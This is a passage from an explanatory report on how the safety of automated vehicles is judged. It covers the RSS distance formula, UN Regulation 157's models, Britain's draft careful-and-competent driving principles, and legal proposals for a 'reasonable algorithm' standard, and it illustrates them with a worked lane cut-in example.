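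Suppose both cars are doing 30 m/s, the response time is 0.5 seconds, a is 2 m/s², b is 4 m/s² and B is 8 m/s². Then:

d = 15 + 0.25 + 120.1 − 56.25 ≈ 79 metres

The result depends heavily on B:

| Hardest braking expected of the car in front | Minimum distance at 30 m/s |
|---|---|
| 4 m/s² | 23 m |
| 6 m/s² | 60 m |
| 7.6 m/s² | 76 m |
| 8 m/s² | 79 m |

Many cars can brake at 8 m/s² on a dry road, so 79 metres is the cautious choice, but other drivers are more likely to pull into a gap that long. The 60 metres in the second row is the distance a car doing 30 m/s covers in two seconds, which is the gap the British Highway Code recommends. But a car that keeps this distance relies on the driver in front braking less hard than Regulation 157's threshold model does.

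Choosing b also requires a judgement about other drivers. If the car behind braked at 7.6 m/s² instead of 4, it could follow at 22 metres instead of 79, but a third car following it might not stop in time. Each number in the formula therefore depends on what one driver may reasonably assume about another. The first version of Regulation 157 used a table of distances instead of a formula, and required a gap of 26.7 metres at 60 km/h. With the values above, the formula would require 30 metres at that speed if B is 8 m/s² and 24 metres if B is 6.

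In the cut-in, RSS would require 110 metres between the two cars because the car in front is slower. The other driver moved across with a gap of only 23 metres and so created the danger, but the automated car must still respond. If it starts braking at 4 m/s² within half a second of the danger arising, it needs about 17.5 metres to match the other car's speed. It can avoid the crash if the situation counts as dangerous under RSS's rule for sideways distances within about half a second of the other car's first movement. If the automated car does not brake in time, both drivers have broken a rule.

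### Asking the public what careful driving is

Britain has started with a description of good driving instead of a simulated driver or a formula. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the transport secretary to prepare a statement of safety principles and to consider it when deciding whether a vehicle can drive itself safely. The principles must aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make British roads safer than they would be without these vehicles.

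On 17 June 2026, the government published ten draft principles for consultation in the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026). To write them, officials first looked for behaviours that people associate with careful and competent driving, using research with the public and 80 responses to a 2025 call for evidence. They found five themes: control of the vehicle, dealing with hazards, obeying traffic rules, interacting with other road users, and adapting to conditions. Each theme became one or more principles. Other principles cover matters specific to automated vehicles, such as staying within the limits of the system's design, and one is that the vehicles should improve road safety for everyone.

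In the public research, participants in six workshops across three places discussed whether "careful and competent" was the right standard. Support was moderate, but stronger when people understood that the standard was higher than average driving. Participants often found the phrase ambiguous. They described careful driving in terms of behaviours, such as anticipating hazards and choosing a suitable speed, and rarely in terms of crash statistics. One participant suggested the advanced driving exam as a benchmark, and others liked the idea.

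Discussions like these are a good way to find out what people think the words mean. They are weaker evidence of how many people would accept the standard, because participants' opinions shifted with the explanation they were given. A separate DG Cities report, which the Department for Transport also cites, found that a standard higher than "careful and competent" could significantly increase public support for automated vehicles.

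To test for these behaviours, Britain's driving-test agency and its vehicle-approval agency have adapted the framework that examiners use for human drivers, initially to judge applications to run commercial pilots. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more specific standard, under which a careful and competent driver is one good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. The programme has its own entry requirements, so the definition is not circular.

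### Objections to the British standard

Respondents to the call for evidence disagreed about whether the standard was high enough. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) summary of responses reports that some thought it unambitious for machines that never get tired or distracted. Some also suspected that it meant accepting the present number of road deaths. Others considered it realistic and thought a higher standard would delay the benefits of the technology. One respondent worried that a higher standard might make the vehicles seem excessively cautious to other road users.

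The government chose "careful and competent". It argues that nobody has defined a higher standard, that many of the behaviours people suggested for one were the same as those for "careful and competent", and that Britain should stay in line with a new UN regulation on automated driving. The government expects that regulation to take effect in early 2027 if countries adopt it. The argument about definitions is weak on its own, because respondents complained that "careful and competent" is undefined too. A few pointed out that case law sets no absolute standard for careless or dangerous driving either. Keeping to common international rules is a better reason, although it would support whichever standard other countries had chosen.

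Some respondents wanted a numerical target, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. The government replied that early deployments would be too small to show whether a vehicle had met such a target. Britain has roughly five road deaths per billion vehicle miles. Even if a fleet killed nobody, it would have to drive about 600 million miles to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher. Less serious crashes are more common, so testing a target based on them would take far less driving.

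Some evidence of this kind comes from America. Officials cite research by Waymo, a driverless taxi company, which found 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries over 56.7 million miles than with human drivers. But they acknowledge that this comparison is with average drivers and that other companies' vehicles may do worse. The average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Under the draft principles, comparisons with humans should use sober, attentive and law-abiding drivers who are representative of those in Great Britain. Neither Waymo's comparison nor the American near-crash data is limited to such drivers.

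The government also assumes that if each vehicle behaves carefully and competently, the whole fleet will be as safe as careful and competent drivers. That may not follow, because a vehicle could do well in every behaviour an examiner checks and still have a rare fault that thousands of identical vehicles share. The Act partly guards against this by requiring a yearly assessment of how the vehicles perform on the road.

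Other respondents thought the plans relied too heavily on safety cases written by manufacturers, with too little independent checking, or doubted that simulations and structured tests could capture real road conditions. Respondents agreed more about fairness. Of the 59 who answered, 85% wanted a principle on equality and fairness, and many opposed accepting better average safety if some road users became less safe. Under the draft principles, vehicles should avoid any disproportionate increase in risk to a particular group. However, no disability groups took part in the call for evidence, so the responses cannot show whether disabled people consider this protection adequate.

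A rule about reaction times has to define when the hazard begins, as well as set a time limit. One respondent proposed that automated vehicles should respond faster than 1.6 seconds, which courts are said to regard as a reasonable time for a human to perceive a hazard and respond. The threshold model in Regulation 157 responds in 1.15 seconds, but it brakes later than most of the drivers in the American recordings because its response time is measured from a later moment.

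After the consultation, a draft of the principles goes to Parliament, which must approve it before it can take effect. The government expects the wider rules for automated vehicles to be in place in the second half of 2027.

### Should the comparison be with a human or a machine?

All these tests start from the human driver, just as negligence law starts from the reasonable person. Several legal scholars have proposed a "reasonable algorithm" standard instead. In *How Can I Tell if My Algorithm Was Reasonable?*, Chagal-Feferkorn (2021) concludes that reasonableness can generally apply to self-learning systems if the standard accounts for how their decisions differ from people's. The standard should also protect and compensate victims without discouraging useful technology.

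Judging a machine against a human driver is a familiar standard, and it gives an injured person the same protection whether a human or a machine was driving. But it can excuse a machine for a crash that the machine could easily have avoided. In *Reasonable AI*, Diamantis (2025) considers this standard too low for tasks in which AI should outperform people.

Comparing the machine with similar machines would account for its different abilities, but there may be too few of them to provide a baseline, and they may share a weakness. If every manufacturer used the same camera, and that camera missed motorcycles at dusk, missing them would look normal. The court in *The T.J. Hooper* rejected a similar defence from the tugboat owners.

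The best available driving system shows what is technically possible, but using it as the legal minimum would make every other system unreasonable, including many that are safer than human drivers. A new release from one company could immediately put its competitors' cars below the legal standard.

Diamantis proposes a compromise based on crash rates. An algorithm would be negligent if it caused injuries more often than everyone doing the same activity, humans and machines combined. Suppose human drivers cause four injuries per million miles and automated cars cause two. If humans drive 90% of the miles, the combined rate is 3.8. If they drive half, it is 3.0. A system that causes 3.5 injuries per million miles would pass at first and fail later, as better systems became common.

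Diamantis argues that this would encourage companies to release all the algorithms that make people safer overall, and no others. That depends on what the new system replaces. With a combined rate of 3.8 injuries per million miles, a system that causes 3.9 would fail, even though it would prevent injuries if it replaced only human drivers. The combined rate also includes drunk and distracted drivers, whom the British principles would leave out.

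### One cut-in, seven answers

The choice of comparator matters more in some crashes than in others. In the original cut-in, the other car starts 23 metres ahead. Suppose that in a second cut-in it starts 14 metres ahead, with everything else unchanged.

The human comparator is assumed to react at the same point as the median driver in the American recordings, when the other car is 0.23 metres short of the lane marking. If that car is 1.9 metres wide and its lane is 3.5 metres wide, the human starts to brake 0.57 seconds after the car begins to move sideways. The best machine is assumed to start braking after 0.3 seconds. Both then brake as hard as in the threshold model.

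| Test | Crash from 23 m | Crash from 14 m |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation 157, threshold model | Not preventable | Not preventable |
| Regulation 157, fuzzy model | Preventable | Not preventable |
| RSS, with the values above | Both drivers broke a rule | The other driver created the danger, and the automated car is at fault only if it could safely have done more |
| British draft principles | An assessor decides whether the response was timely | An assessor decides whether the response was timely |
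| Typical driver in the recordings | Preventable | Not preventable |
| Best available machine | Preventable | Preventable |
| Combined crash rate | No verdict on a single crash | No verdict on a single crash |

In the first crash, the automated car would be excused only under the threshold model. The human driver would have begun braking with about 17 metres left and needed less than ten. This is a good reason not to use the threshold model alone.

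The best machine would have avoided the second crash, but the careful human would not. The human would have had 8.3 metres left and needed 9.5, while the machine would have had 11. A regulator that promises only the safety of a careful human would have to excuse the automated car, although the technology to avoid the crash existed. The regulator could keep the human standard as the minimum for approval and also publish how every approved system performs on the same set of cut-ins. A manufacturer whose car crashes after a cut-in at 14 metres would then have to explain to buyers, and perhaps to a court, why a competitor's car avoids the same crash.
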